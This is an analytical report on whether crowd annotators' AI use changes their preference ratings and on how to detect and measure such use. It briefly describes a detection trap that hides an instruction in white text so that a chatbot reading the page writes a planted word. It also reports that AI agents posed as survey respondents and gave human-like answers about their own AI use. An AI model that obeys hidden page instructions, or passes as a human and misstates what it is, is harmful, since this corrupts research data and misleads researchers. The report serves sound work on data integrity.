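Before rating anything, PRISM's participants wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded all 1,500 statements for values such as truthfulness and politeness. About 49% of participants asked for truthfulness, and fewer than 25% asked for any other single value. The researchers then ran regressions to test whether these requests varied with familiarity with AI, direct use and frequency of use, along with age, gender, education, region and other characteristics.

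AI use predicted very little. The 16 regressions contain 105 coefficients for the three measures of AI experience. Only four are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about five. This is a rough benchmark because the coefficients aren't independent, but it gives no reason to think that frequent users want different things.

Two of the four significant results are small. Weekly users were 8 percentage points more likely than daily users to object to an AI that pushes its opinions, and people who used AI less than once a year were 7 points less likely to ask for fairness. The other two are versions of the same finding, coded slightly differently. Among people who mentioned AI guardrails, those who were very familiar with AI were about 24 points less likely to favor them. This difference could be real, since frequent chatbot users have had more chances to run into a refusal.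 But only 162 people mentioned guardrails, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale present their regressions as a source of hypotheses, not tests.

The statements are also poorly suited to detecting a shift in taste, because the coding scheme left out requests for brevity or a particular style of language, and people might not think to mention those preferences anyway. People also don't always choose what they ask for. In a sample of 50 conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found two in which the user had picked the response with the most factual mistakes.

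Polls that ask whether people prefer human or AI writing have a similar weakness. They measure attitudes toward AI, whereas an annotator chooses between two particular texts. A reader could tell a pollster that she prefers human authors and still choose GPT-4o's story in a blind test, as most readers did in the experiment on kitsch. If frequent users answered such a poll more favorably toward AI, that would show that they mind the idea of AI writing less, but not that they would rate it higher without knowing its source.

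### What raters reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, come closer to the question because they analyzed PRISM's ratings. They compared 29,347 replies to opening messages, each only with other replies to the same message, so that a generous rater or an easy question couldn't distort the result. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature they measured. A reply that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, other things equal. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" subtracted 2.14.

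Raters differed more than chance would explain in how much they rewarded length. After adjusting for how widely each rater spread their scores, the average reward for length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between raters. If these rewards follow a bell curve, about one rater in eleven prefers the shorter of two otherwise equal replies.

AI use might explain some of that variation, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether it does. They instead tested whether experienced users' ratings matched their stated priorities better than other people's did. For instance, someone who says creativity is important might be expected to give more credit for varied vocabulary. They found no significant difference between people who were very familiar with AI and those who weren't (p = 0.26), or between those who used it at least weekly and those who used it less (p = 0.63).

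This null result is limited evidence that experience doesn't affect ratings. When the researchers measured attributes directly from the text, as they did in this test, participants' stated priorities barely matched their ratings (average coefficient 0.09 points, confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25), so experience had little room to weaken the match. More importantly, two groups can be equally bad at describing their own tastes and still have different tastes.

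Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two replies a person would score higher. A formula based only on the replies predicted 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the rater's demographics and AI experience lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, which suggests the formula had picked up chance patterns in some raters that didn't hold for others.

This result doesn't show that AI experience makes no difference to ratings. The researchers added experience and demographics together, so useless variables could have masked a useful one. No kind of personal information improved accuracy much. The most helpful kind, which came from people's written feedback in other conversations, raised it by only 0.13 points, even though the same study found stable differences in how much people reward length. Groups can therefore differ without making individual choices noticeably easier to predict.

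The written feedback might be worth comparing between frequent and infrequent AI users. The researchers' software detected a request for shorter replies from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, and people who asked for shorter replies rewarded length less. If daily users had tired of wordy chatbots by 2023, a larger share of them than of other participants should have asked for shorter replies. Chen and colleagues don't break these requests down by AI use, but anyone with the public data could.

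### The same people two years later

In September 2025, 530 of PRISM's participants took part in a second study, which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM-X*. Their AI use had grown enormously:

| | Late 2023 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI every day | 5.3% | 32.3% |
| Had never used it | 19.4% | 2.1% |
| Very familiar with it | 25.3% | 49.4% |

About 76% of returning participants used AI more often than before, and 4% used it less. Daily users from 2023 were underrepresented in this group, since about 28 of 110 (25%) came back, compared with 35% of participants overall.

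What people said they wanted from AI changed much less. When shown the instructions they had written in 2023, 92% of participants agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Slightly under half chose to edit them. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalized guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8%.

This procedure probably makes preferences look more stable than they are, because people who are shown their own words and asked whether they still agree can easily say yes. The average edit changed 121 characters, roughly half the length of the average original statement (about 40 words), although Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small.

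When reporting these changes, Kirk and colleagues don't compare people whose AI use rose with people whose use stayed the same, so it remains unclear whether the changes are linked to rising use. Still, use rose for three-quarters of the group. If using AI strongly changed what people say they want, and pushed most of them in the same direction, the 2025 statements should look clearly different from the 2023 ones, but they don't, apart from the interest in personalization. People's taste for length or tone could have changed without these statements showing it, because what people say about their broad priorities reveals little about how much they reward such features.

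### Why the two rounds of ratings can't simply be compared

The difference between each person's 2023 and 2025 ratings doesn't isolate a shift in taste, because almost everything else had changed too.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 21 models from many developers | Four versions of Llama 3.1, two of them trained on the 2023 ratings |
| Judgment of the opening replies | A score for each | A choice of one favorite |
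| Rest of the conversation | Continued with the highest-rated model | Continued with all four, then scored and ranked them |
| Topics | Free choice, personal values, controversial issues | The same, plus emotional wellbeing |

If raters gave more credit for flattery in 2025 than in 2023, they might have come to like it more. The newer models might also have flattered more skillfully, or more of the conversations might have been about topics where flattery is welcome, such as stress rather than tax policy.

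People are also inconsistent within a single session. In 2025, after a set of conversations, participants gave their highest score and their top rank to the same model only 68.8% of the time, although they were judging the same transcripts both times. If a participant favored a different kind of response two years later, the change might only reflect this ordinary inconsistency.

Despite these problems, one result suggests that two years of AI use did not overturn raters' taste. In 2025, the two models trained on the 2023 ratings won 31.8% and 28.5% of first choices, compared with 22.0% for the version without that training. The people choosing were some of those who had supplied the ratings, and most of them now used AI far more often. If their taste had been overturned, training on their old ratings should not have helped.

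It is weaker evidence against a smaller shift. Much of the trained models' advantage came from their longer replies, and people rewarded length in both rounds. In 2025, an extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57, so if two replies were otherwise equal, one that was 100 characters longer would win about 61% of the time. We can't tell whether the same people would have rewarded length more or less in 2023, because they were then scoring different models on a slider.

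### Other reasons frequent users might differ

Even if an analysis found that frequent users rate responses differently, AI use might not be the cause. Frequent users differ from other people in many ways, some of which are associated with wanting different things from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men in PRISM were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for a kind or supportive AI. People with graduate degrees were also less likely to ask for one, and more likely to ask for truthfulness. Their paper cites research in which men, younger people and the more educated had more positive attitudes to AI, so these groups may well be overrepresented among frequent users.

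If 70% of frequent users were men, compared with 45% of everyone else, gender alone would make frequent users about 3 points less likely to ask for a supportive AI (0.25 × 12.5), even if using AI had changed nobody's mind. A company that compared the two groups without adjusting for gender might conclude that heavy use had made people less interested in a supportive AI.

Researchers can adjust for age, gender, education and country, which PRISM recorded. Occupation is harder to adjust for, because PRISM recorded whether people worked full-time, studied or were retired, but not what job they did. This matters because a programmer's work may lead her both to want short, literal answers and to use a chatbot every day. The answers about using AI for programming or professional writing are only a partial substitute for occupation.

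Another problem is that participants wrote their own prompts. Chen and colleagues found that raters favor longer replies more strongly when the opening message is long or the topic is controversial. If experienced users write longer messages, as seems likely, they will appear to prefer long replies more strongly than beginners do. That difference might disappear if both groups rated replies to the same message.

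The most serious difficulty may be that people's existing tastes affect how much they use AI. Someone who liked ChatGPT's manner on first trying it had more reason to keep using it than someone who found it irritating. Frequent users would then favor chatbot-like responses because of a taste they already had, rather than one they acquired through use. PRISM participants reported their AI use before they rated anything, but this doesn't rule out the problem, since their tastes may have come before both the use and the ratings.

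The second round of data allows a partial check of whether raters' tastes came before their daily AI use. About 171 of the returning participants were using AI every day by 2025, and at least 143 of them had not been daily users in 2023. A researcher could compare the 2023 ratings of these new daily users with those of people who never became daily users. If the future daily users already gave more credit for length, lists or praise, their taste came first. If the two groups rated alike in 2023 but differed in 2025, exposure would be a more plausible cause, although a new job or some other change could still explain both the use and the taste.

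### The comparison PRISM already permits

A researcher could test for a difference in taste by adding one term to the model that Chen and colleagues used. In simplified form:

score = conversation average + (b + d × F) × L + other terms

L is the length of a reply, in standard deviations above or below the other replies to the same message. F is 1 if the rater used AI at least once a week and 0 otherwise. An extra standard deviation of length adds b points to the ratings of less frequent users and b + d points to the ratings of frequent users. If b were 6 and d were −2, less frequent users would add 6 points for the extra length and frequent users would add 4. The other terms account for which model wrote the reply, its position on the screen, and its other features.

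The same calculation would work for lists, refusals or praise of the user. The researcher should also let the value of length vary with the rater's age, gender, education and country, and with the length and topic of her opening message. Otherwise d would include the effects of these variables.

PRISM is large enough to reveal a moderate difference but not a small one. In the full sample, 426 people (28%) used AI at least weekly. The average reward for length is 5.56 points, with a standard error of 0.31. If frequent and infrequent users' ratings are equally noisy, the standard error of d would be about 0.69, and the analysis would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.9 points, a third of the average reward. Only 110 people used AI daily, so a difference between them and everyone else would have to be about 3.3 points to have the same chance of being detected. These figures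 are optimistic because adjusting for other characteristics would make the estimate less precise.

The analysis should compare the spread within each group as well as the average, in case some frequent users have come to like a style while others have tired of it. PRISM can't show which individual raters have done which. Participants held a median of six conversations, and when Chen and colleagues estimated each person's taste from each half of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02. But they could still estimate how much taste varies between people, and the same method would show whether it varies more among frequent users than among others.

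The 2025 data offer a better comparison in one respect, since daily users made up a third of participants, up from a twentieth. They also allow a fairer comparison across the two rounds. Everyone who returned used the same new models and did the same new task, so these changes should affect people whose AI use rose about as much as people whose use didn't. A researcher could use the 2023 scores to identify each participant's favorite opening reply, estimate how strongly each group favored longer replies in both years, and compare the groups' changes.

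The comparison group would be small. Only about 20% of participants, or 106 people, reported the same frequency of use in both years, and about 21 reported using AI less. Some of the 106 had already chosen the highest option, daily use, in 2023, so their actual use may have grown a good deal.

Even a precise answer for 2023 might not apply to annotators today. The heaviest users in PRISM had known ChatGPT for about a year. PRISM's researchers also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, and 13% of the replies that Chen and colleagues analyzed broke off mid-sentence. Someone who preferred the shorter of two such replies might still want a long answer with headings and bullet points when asking for help with taxes.

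## How can annotators' AI use and exposure be measured?

A company can get a usable measure of an annotator's AI exposure by asking a few short questions. On-task AI use is harder to measure, because annotators have reasons to hide it and researchers have designed most detection methods for written answers. No method tested so far can show whether a chatbot chose a particular preference label.

Exposure is a property of the annotator, so the company needs only one record per person, provided it keeps that record up to date. An annotator may use AI on one pair and not the next, so measuring on-task use requires either evidence about individual labels or an estimate of the rate across the whole rater pool.

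### Signs of AI use in written answers

Where annotators have to write a justification, a company can use the methods that researchers have tried on surveys.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Whom it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | People willing to admit AI use | People who fear the consequences or have forgotten | Careless people who tick "yes" |
| Paste and keystroke records | Text brought in from a chatbot | Retyped text, and verdicts read off a phone | People who draft in a word processor |
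| Tab switches | Visits to a chatbot in the same browser | A chatbot on a second device | People who look up a fact or check their email |
| Trap questions | Answers copied without thought | People who answer the trap themselves | People with unusual answers |
| Text classifiers | Text written entirely by a model | Text a person wrote and a model polished | People whose style resembles a model's |
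| Human reviewers | Familiar AI phrasing | Plain or edited AI text | Fluent, formal writers |

Some of these signs are weaker evidence than they seem. In the drone survey by Xu and Malkin, a rule based on frequent tab switching agreed with their other evidence for 79.9% of participants. But they suspected only 46 of 199 people, so a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed 77% of the time. The people they suspected were also slower, taking a median of 10 minutes compared with 6 for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet unusual speed was one of the two signs mentioned most in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) of researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use in their data, 28 listed speed and 28 listed an AI-like writing style.

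Trap questions work best on people who send everything to a chatbot. Xu and Malkin asked, "What's the shape of a red ball?" Among the people they suspected of using AI, 41.3% answered with more than one word, compared with 5.9% of the others. Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text that a person wouldn't see but a chatbot would read, and 1.6% of participants wrote the planted word, "hazelnut". They still found identical nonsensical answers from a few participants who had passed this check and hadn't tried to copy or paste.

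Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) found that people could tell AI-written survey text from human text with 76% accuracy, which is better than chance. In Xu and Malkin's study, the paste rules and self-reports flagged 11 people whom two raters judged to be genuine, and did not flag six whom the raters suspected of using AI.

Text classifiers have trouble with the case that matters most for justifications, in which an annotator chooses a response herself and has a chatbot improve her wording. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested six detectors on answers from three surveys that predate ChatGPT, along with AI-written answers generated for the study. When a model had written the whole answer, the best detector for each survey gave it a higher AI score than a human answer 81% to 93% of the time. When a model had only polished a person's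 answer, this fell to between 64% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Why a click leaves so little evidence

Detectors designed for written answers don't cover preference labels, because annotators choose A or B without writing or pasting anything. According to Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?*, its tool for detecting chatbot use looks at pasting and tab switching only on free-text questions. It could therefore check a written justification but not the label.

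A company can look for copying by asking a chatbot to judge the same pairs as an annotator and counting how often their choices match over many pairs. Suppose an honest annotator matches the chatbot on 65% of pairs, and someone who copies it matches on 95%, because the chatbot may answer differently when asked again. A single match is very weak evidence of copying. Over 100 pairs, the honest annotator would match about 65 times, give or take 10, so a copier with 95 matches would stand out. But someone who consulted the chatbot on one pair in ten would match about 68 times, which is well within the range expected from an honest annotator.

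A high match rate also doesn't prove cheating, because a heavy user whose taste has moved toward the chatbot's will match it more often without copying it.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) partly solves this problem by checking whether an annotator's choices contain information that the chatbot's don't. The company groups the pairs by which response the chatbot chose. Within each group, it measures how often the annotator and a second annotator agree about the same pair, then subtracts how often her choice on one pair matches the second annotator's choice on a different pair.

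Suppose that, among the pairs for which the chatbot chose A, 90% of people also choose A on half and 30% do on the other half. Two honest annotators will agree 70% of the time on the same pair and 52% of the time on different pairs, so each scores the difference, 0.18. An annotator who copies the chatbot always chooses A and matches an honest colleague 60% of the time whether or not they are judging the same pair, so she scores zero. An annotator who leans toward the chatbot's taste should still score above zero, because some of her choices depend on differences between pairs that the chatbot's choices don't reflect.

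The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot responses, replacing some annotators with simulated cheats. Some cheats reported GPT-4's verdict on every pair, while others clicked mostly at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The method gave a real annotator a higher score than a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. That is accurate enough to choose people for a closer look, but not to dismiss anyone. The method also depends on the company guessing which model the cheats use, and the test didn't include annotators who copied a model's answers only on difficult pairs.

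Recording how annotators read could add evidence about individual labels. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people on Prolific judge pairs of responses on a page that blurred the text except where the mouse was pointing. The page recorded which words each person uncovered and for how long. People reread something in 54% of trials, most often the response they went on to choose. They took about a third of a second per word, so an average pair took about a minute and a half to read.

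The blurring would make it harder to send a chatbot a screenshot, and an annotator who copied a verdict without reading would leave a nearly empty record. But a sparse record doesn't prove copying, because people often skip text for good reasons. Annotators tended to stop before the end, especially in the response they rejected, and reading less of the text wasn't associated with more disagreement. An annotator who reads both responses and then asks a chatbot on her phone would leave a normal record, perhaps with a pause before the click, which an ordinary interruption could also cause.

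De Langis and colleagues didn't look for AI use, so nobody knows how well reading records would detect it. A company could find out by telling some annotators to consult a chatbot on certain pairs, then comparing the records with and without chatbot use. It should pay annotators for the extra time, since the main complaint in the pilot study was that the mouse tracking slowed people down.

### From flagged answers to a true rate

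Every detector misses some AI use and wrongly flags some unassisted work, so the share of answers it flags is not the share that involved AI. A company can correct for this if it knows how often the detector makes each mistake. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) defines the false negative rate as the share of AI text that a detector classifies as human, and the false positive rate as the share of human text that it classifies as AI. The correction uses the complements of these rates, which are sensitivity (the share of AI-assisted answers that the detector flags) and specificity (the share of unassisted answers that it does not flag).

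true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 26% of justifications, the estimated share that are AI-assisted is (0.26 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.75, or 28%. As a check, if 280 of 1,000 justifications were AI-assisted, the detector would flag 224 of those (80%) and 36 of the other 720 (5%), for a total of 260, or 26%.

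A correction of this kind raised one estimate in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* only slightly, from 33.3% to 35.4%. The researchers had trained and tested their classifier on summaries from the same task. When the error rates come from a different task, the formula can give a badly wrong answer. If a detector flags 26% of answers, the estimate depends on its real error rates as follows:

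| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 17% |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | −8%, which is impossible |

Error rates do change this much between tasks. Wang and colleagues built a detector for AI agents that pretend to be survey respondents, and set it to flag 5% of human respondents. It caught 45% of the agents in a mental health survey, but only 10.5% in one about researchers' use of social media. If agents had completed 30% of the social media survey, the detector would have flagged 6.7% of respondents. A researcher who used the sensitivity from the mental health survey would have estimated that only about 4% were agents.

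When AI use is rare, a small error in a detector's assumed specificity can greatly distort the estimated rate of use. If 1% of answers are AI-assisted, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag 5.75% of all answers, and most of those flags would be wrong. A company that corrected for the detector's errors but assumed a specificity of 0.96 would estimate that 2.3% of answers were AI-assisted, more than twice the true rate.

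Published accuracy figures can also omit the sensitivity required by the formula. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Prolific's tool for free-text answers had a precision of 98.7% (the share of its flags that were correct) and a false positive rate of 0.6%, but it doesn't report the sensitivity. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 46% if half of the test answers were AI-assisted, or about 91% if a third were. Precision also falls when AI use is rarer. If 1% of answers were AI-assisted, about 40% of the flags would be wrong even with a sensitivity of 91%.

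A company should therefore measure both error rates on its own task. It can estimate specificity by having some annotators write justifications under supervision without AI, and sensitivity by telling others to use a chatbot. Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because people told to use AI may not behave like people who use it secretly. Xu and Malkin tried this with 88 student volunteers and found that some pasted long chatbot answers without shortening them, which made the answers easy to spot. Real crowdworkers also often browse other websites during a survey, but the students didn't, so a detector tested on them could wrongly flag more people when used online.

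### What a record of exposure should contain

A useful record covers the amount, recency and source of the AI output an annotator reads, what she uses AI for, and how many hours she has spent rating AI responses for pay. For a full-time rater, those hours may account for most of her exposure. If she rates for 30 hours a week and uses a chatbot at home for 20 minutes a day, more than 90% of her exposure time comes from work.

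PRISM's question about frequency had "every day" as its highest option, which says little now that daily use is common. In September 2026, 32.2% of the 500 Prolific workers whom Sehgal and colleagues asked used ChatGPT at least daily. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, describe a scale from 0 ("I never use AI") to 10 ("I use AI all the time"). It is quick to answer, but one person's 7 may be another's 4. Days and minutes are easier to compare between people. A short questionnaire could look like this:

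| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| 1. On how many of the past 7 days did you use an AI chatbot or assistant, apart from paid rating work? | 0 to 7 |
| 2. On a typical day when you used one, how long did you spend with it? | Under 10 minutes; 10–30 minutes; 30–60 minutes; 1–2 hours; 2–4 hours; over 4 hours |
| 3. When did you last use one, apart from paid rating work? | Today; yesterday; 2–7 days ago; 8–30 days ago; longer ago; never |
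| 4. Which ones did you use in the past 30 days, and which did you use most? | A list of current assistants; other; not sure |
| 5. What did you use them for? Mark the main purpose. | Programming; writing or editing; looking things up; personal advice or conversation; fiction or play; other |
| 6. When did you start using one at least weekly? | Month and year; never |
| 7. How many hours have you spent rating AI responses for pay in the past 7 days, for any company? | A number |
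| 8. How many hours in total, since you first did such work? | Under 10; 10–100; 100–500; 500–2,000; over 2,000; not sure |

The first two answers can be used to estimate weekly hours. Someone who used a chatbot on five days for 30 to 60 minutes a day spent roughly four hours with it. Question 4 matters because familiarity with one assistant's style doesn't necessarily make another's more appealing. Question 5 matters because the ChatGPT trial with assigned topics found different effects for personal and non-personal conversations. A company can partly answer questions 7 and 8 from its own records, and it may also know which models wrote the responses, but annotators often work for several companies.

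The answers should cover the weeks in which the annotator produced the labels. A company that collects labels for six months could repeat questions 1 to 5 and 7 every month, which would also show which annotators' AI use is rising.

The questionnaire leaves out AI text that people read without knowing it, such as news articles and colleagues' emails. People also misjudge how long they spend on routine activities. And the questionnaire won't reveal whether an AI agent did an annotator's work, since the nine agents in the study by Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues rated their own AI use within the range of human answers.

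### Usage logs and recognition tests

Logs are more precise than memory. A donated ChatGPT history shows when each message was sent, often which version of the model replied, and what the conversation was about. Logs also show how much use a survey answer represents. The 425 people who donated both sets of records to Sehgal and colleagues had all said they used ChatGPT at least weekly, and the median donor sent just 1.18 messages a day.

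A company could also match the times in an annotator's chat history to its own records of when she labeled each pair, much as Sehgal and colleagues matched histories to Prolific studies. This would work even if she used the chatbot on her phone, because the history is tied to her account rather than her computer.

But logs leave out deleted conversations and other companies' chatbots, and they show when a reply arrived but not how long anyone spent reading it. Many people also won't share them. Of 2,884 Prolific workers who qualified for the original study, 767 (27%) completed it and donated their ChatGPT history. When the researchers later asked these 767 for their Prolific records, 425 (55%) provided them. Those who didn't had used ChatGPT about as much as those who did, but no such comparison exists for the 2,117 who never donated their ChatGPT history.

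Logs are therefore best for checking answers to the questionnaire. If 100 annotators volunteered their chat histories, the company could see whether people who report four hours a week use a chatbot more than people who report one, and whether heavy users underestimate their use.

A recognition test measures whether an annotator can identify a particular model's style. She could read 40 pairs of responses of similar length, each with one response from that model and one from another, and say which is which. Guessing would give about 20 correct answers, and only about one guesser in 50 would get 27 or more. Annotators can't exaggerate their familiarity with a model on this test, as they can on a questionnaire, but they could hide it by choosing wrong answers on purpose.

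The test score is a poor substitute for hours of use. Some of the expert readers hired by Russell and colleagues were good at recognizing articles written by Claude without having used it, and a person can use a chatbot for months without noticing how it writes. The company would also have to write a new test whenever the model's style changed. No known study has compared scores on such a test with usage logs. The test would be most useful for studying whether annotators favor their usual assistant because they recognize it.

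### Asking when honesty could cost someone a job

Exposure to AI outside work breaks no rule, so most annotators can answer the questionnaire truthfully without risk. Admitting to AI use on a task is riskier. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed AI use in their data, 17 rejected the submissions, 17 blocked the workers, and seven withheld payment. People also hide AI use when the risk is smaller. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 users of language models said they had kept their use secret at some point.

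The simplest way to protect annotators who admit to using AI is to keep their answers from anyone who decides on pay or dismissal. Xu and Malkin told participants that their answer wouldn't affect their payment, but nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI, including the participants the researchers had flagged. A contractor has even more reason to doubt such a promise from her employer. An outside research group could collect the answers after payment, withhold the names and report only totals to the company.

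Self-reported AI use also depends on how honest people are. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that men, Republicans and people newer to Prolific were among the groups more likely to say they had used AI to help write answers. These groups may use AI more, or they may just be more willing to admit it.

A company can go further and use a randomized response survey, in which chance determines some of the answers, so nobody can be sure what a particular "yes" means. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) traces the method to a 1965 paper by Warner. Suppose 600 annotators each roll a die in private before answering "Have you used a chatbot to choose between two responses on this project?" Anyone who rolls a 1 says "yes", anyone who rolls a 6 says "no", and everyone else tells the truth.

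If 220 people (36.7%) say "yes", the company can work backward. An annotator who has used a chatbot says "yes" with probability 5/6, and one who hasn't does so with probability 1/6:

true rate = (0.367 − 1/6) / (5/6 − 1/6) = 0.20 / 0.667 = 30%

This is the same correction as for the detector, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 5/6. The die sets both error rates in advance, so they don't have to be estimated from another task. It protects annotators only partly. A manager who fired all 220 people who said "yes" would fire about 150 who had used a chatbot and 70 who had not. Annotators should use their own die, because a company could record the result of a virtual one.

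A company could also run a list experiment, as Sehgal and colleagues did. Suppose 500 people see three harmless statements and say how many are true of them, and their answers average 1.40. Another 500 see the same three plus "I have used a chatbot to choose between two responses on this project", and their answers average 1.62. The difference of 0.22 suggests that 22% have done so. The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the others (*Hidden Topics*, 2026).

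Researchers have to choose the harmless statements carefully, because anyone who says all four statements are true has admitted to the sensitive one. Sehgal and colleagues therefore used a mix of harmless statements that many, some and few workers would agree with, and only about 1% of people gave the maximum count. They also gave everyone two lists, one of which included the statement about AI, so that every participant contributed to the estimate.

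Both methods need large groups. With 600 people, the die method has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 4 for a direct question answered honestly. With 40 people, the die method's margin is about 22 points. List experiments are usually even less precise. With typical variation in the counts, the 22% above would have a margin of about 10 points. Sehgal and colleagues used about four times as many people for their list experiment as for their direct question, but the list experiment's confidence interval was still wider (9.7% to 18.7%, compared with 8.7% to 14.3%).

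The two estimates didn't differ significantly, so fear may not be the main reason Prolific workers underreport AI use, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate effect. The question covered any AI help with any study, whether or not the researchers allowed it. Contractors under a strict ban might answer quite differently under the two methods.

Neither method identifies which annotators used AI or which labels came from a chatbot. Both suit a company that wants to know whether it has a problem, and they could help it check a detector's estimate.

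### Consent and privacy

Measuring exposure can harm annotators even if the company never looks for cheating. People who use ChatGPT often are more likely to use it on a task, so a manager could treat an honest report of four hours' use a day as grounds for suspicion. Annotators will answer more truthfully if the company says who will see the answers and rules out using them in decisions about work.

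Chat histories are the most sensitive of these records, since they may describe an illness, a divorce or another client's business. To measure exposure, a company needs only totals, such as minutes per week for each model and purpose. A program on the annotator's computer could calculate these totals and let her check them before she sends anything. Comparing chat histories with particular labels would require more detail, and therefore separate consent.

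Sehgal and colleagues' consent form for Prolific records said that they might link people's answers to earlier research records, but didn't specifically mention ChatGPT histories. A university ethics board approved the study, and a more explicit form might have discouraged the heaviest AI users from taking part. An employer would have less excuse for being vague, because it can dismiss people over what it finds. Its annotators may also feel unable to refuse, so those who decline to share logs should get the same work and pay as those who agree.

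Researchers also need to tell participants what they record during a task. Xu and Malkin's consent form stated that the page would record participants' typing, clicks, mouse movements and IP addresses. De Langis and colleagues warn that mouse-tracking data could reveal who someone is, and WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises checking whether methods based on IP addresses comply with EU data protection rules. A company can reduce the privacy risk by keeping less data. Prolific says that it doesn't view the submissions its automated tools check and can access only the result.

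Even a result without the underlying data can affect someone's income. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* tells participants that flags are sometimes wrong and that a researcher should review them. But if Prolific temporarily restricts a participant from taking studies, its support staff can't lift the restriction, so the participant has to wait for a timer to run out.

Exposure data from a small rater pool can identify people even without their names. If only one of 40 annotators is a Welsh-speaking lawyer who uses Grok for four hours a day, her colleagues could recognize her. The company could record hours of use in broad ranges, keep the data apart from personnel files, and delete individual records after the analysis.

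## How can rater pools with different exposure be compared?

A company can compare heavy and light AI users by having both groups judge the same response pairs without AI help. With 108 people per group and 50 judgments from each person, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as 50% versus 55%. This test shows whether the groups' tastes differ, but to show that AI use caused the difference, the company would also have to randomly assign how much AI people use, or which kind.

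### The test

Each person could judge 70 pairs in two sessions a few days apart.

| Kind of pair | Number per person | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two models' responses to the same prompt | 25 | To resemble ordinary labeling work |
| One response in two styles | 25 | To isolate a single feature |
| One response with an error and one without | 10 | To measure skill |
| Pairs from the first session, with A and B swapped | 10 | To measure consistency |

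Ordinary pairs are realistic, but their features are hard to separate. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between two anonymous models' responses. With no other features accounted for, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% after accounting for other formatting, and to 11% after also accounting for length and language. Responses with more bold text also tend to be longer and contain more lists, so votes can't fully show which of these features people like.

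Pairs of responses that differ by a single edit avoid this problem. An editor could take the plain instructions for canceling a gym membership and add only the opening praise, or only the bold headings. If heavy users choose the version with praise more often than light users do, no other difference between the two versions can explain it.

Both groups should judge pairs drawn at random from the same pool. If the pool has 500 pairs that test taste, each pair will get about 11 judgments from each group, so a few unusual pairs can't determine the result. The company should also generate all the responses beforehand, which avoids the problem with PRISM, whose raters wrote their own prompts.

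Raters shouldn't know which model wrote a response, so the company should remove any sentence in which a model names itself. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people compare three styles of chatbot, they called the chatbots Models A, B and C and randomized which style each letter stood for. The order of the two responses should also be random, so that a habit of clicking on the left doesn't favor either style. Random order also provides a weak check for raters copying a chatbot's choices. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of PRISM's participants, a response's position on the screen influenced it much more than it influenced the real people.

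The instructions for comparing rater pools should let raters choose according to their own taste. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 Prolific workers compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries and chose the one they would prefer to receive. NVIDIA's stricter guidelines would suit this comparison less well, because two groups with different tastes could both follow them and give the same labels.

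Raters should not use AI during the test. Otherwise, the heavy users' labels might differ only because a chatbot produced more of them. Supervised sessions would be the safest way to enforce this rule.

The company can use the pairs with an error to separate taste from skill if it also varies the style. The correct response should have the chatbot style in half of these pairs, and the wrong one should have it in the other half. Suppose light users choose the correct response 80% of the time in both halves. If heavy users are more skilled, they might choose it 88% of the time in both. If they have the same skill but like the style more, they might choose it 84% of the time when it has the style and 75% when the wrong response does.

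The test would be cheap for an AI company. At a minute and a half per pair, 216 people would need about 380 hours in total. At $14 an hour, the rate for the study of ChatGPT queries, their wages would come to about $5,300.

### An exposure term for the Bradley–Terry model

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives every rater the same probability of choosing A. Statisticians often extend it with differences between the two items, such as their length. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that this extension still leaves out differences between the people who judge, and that much of the statistical theory for including them remains open. For a comparison of two groups, one extra term is enough:

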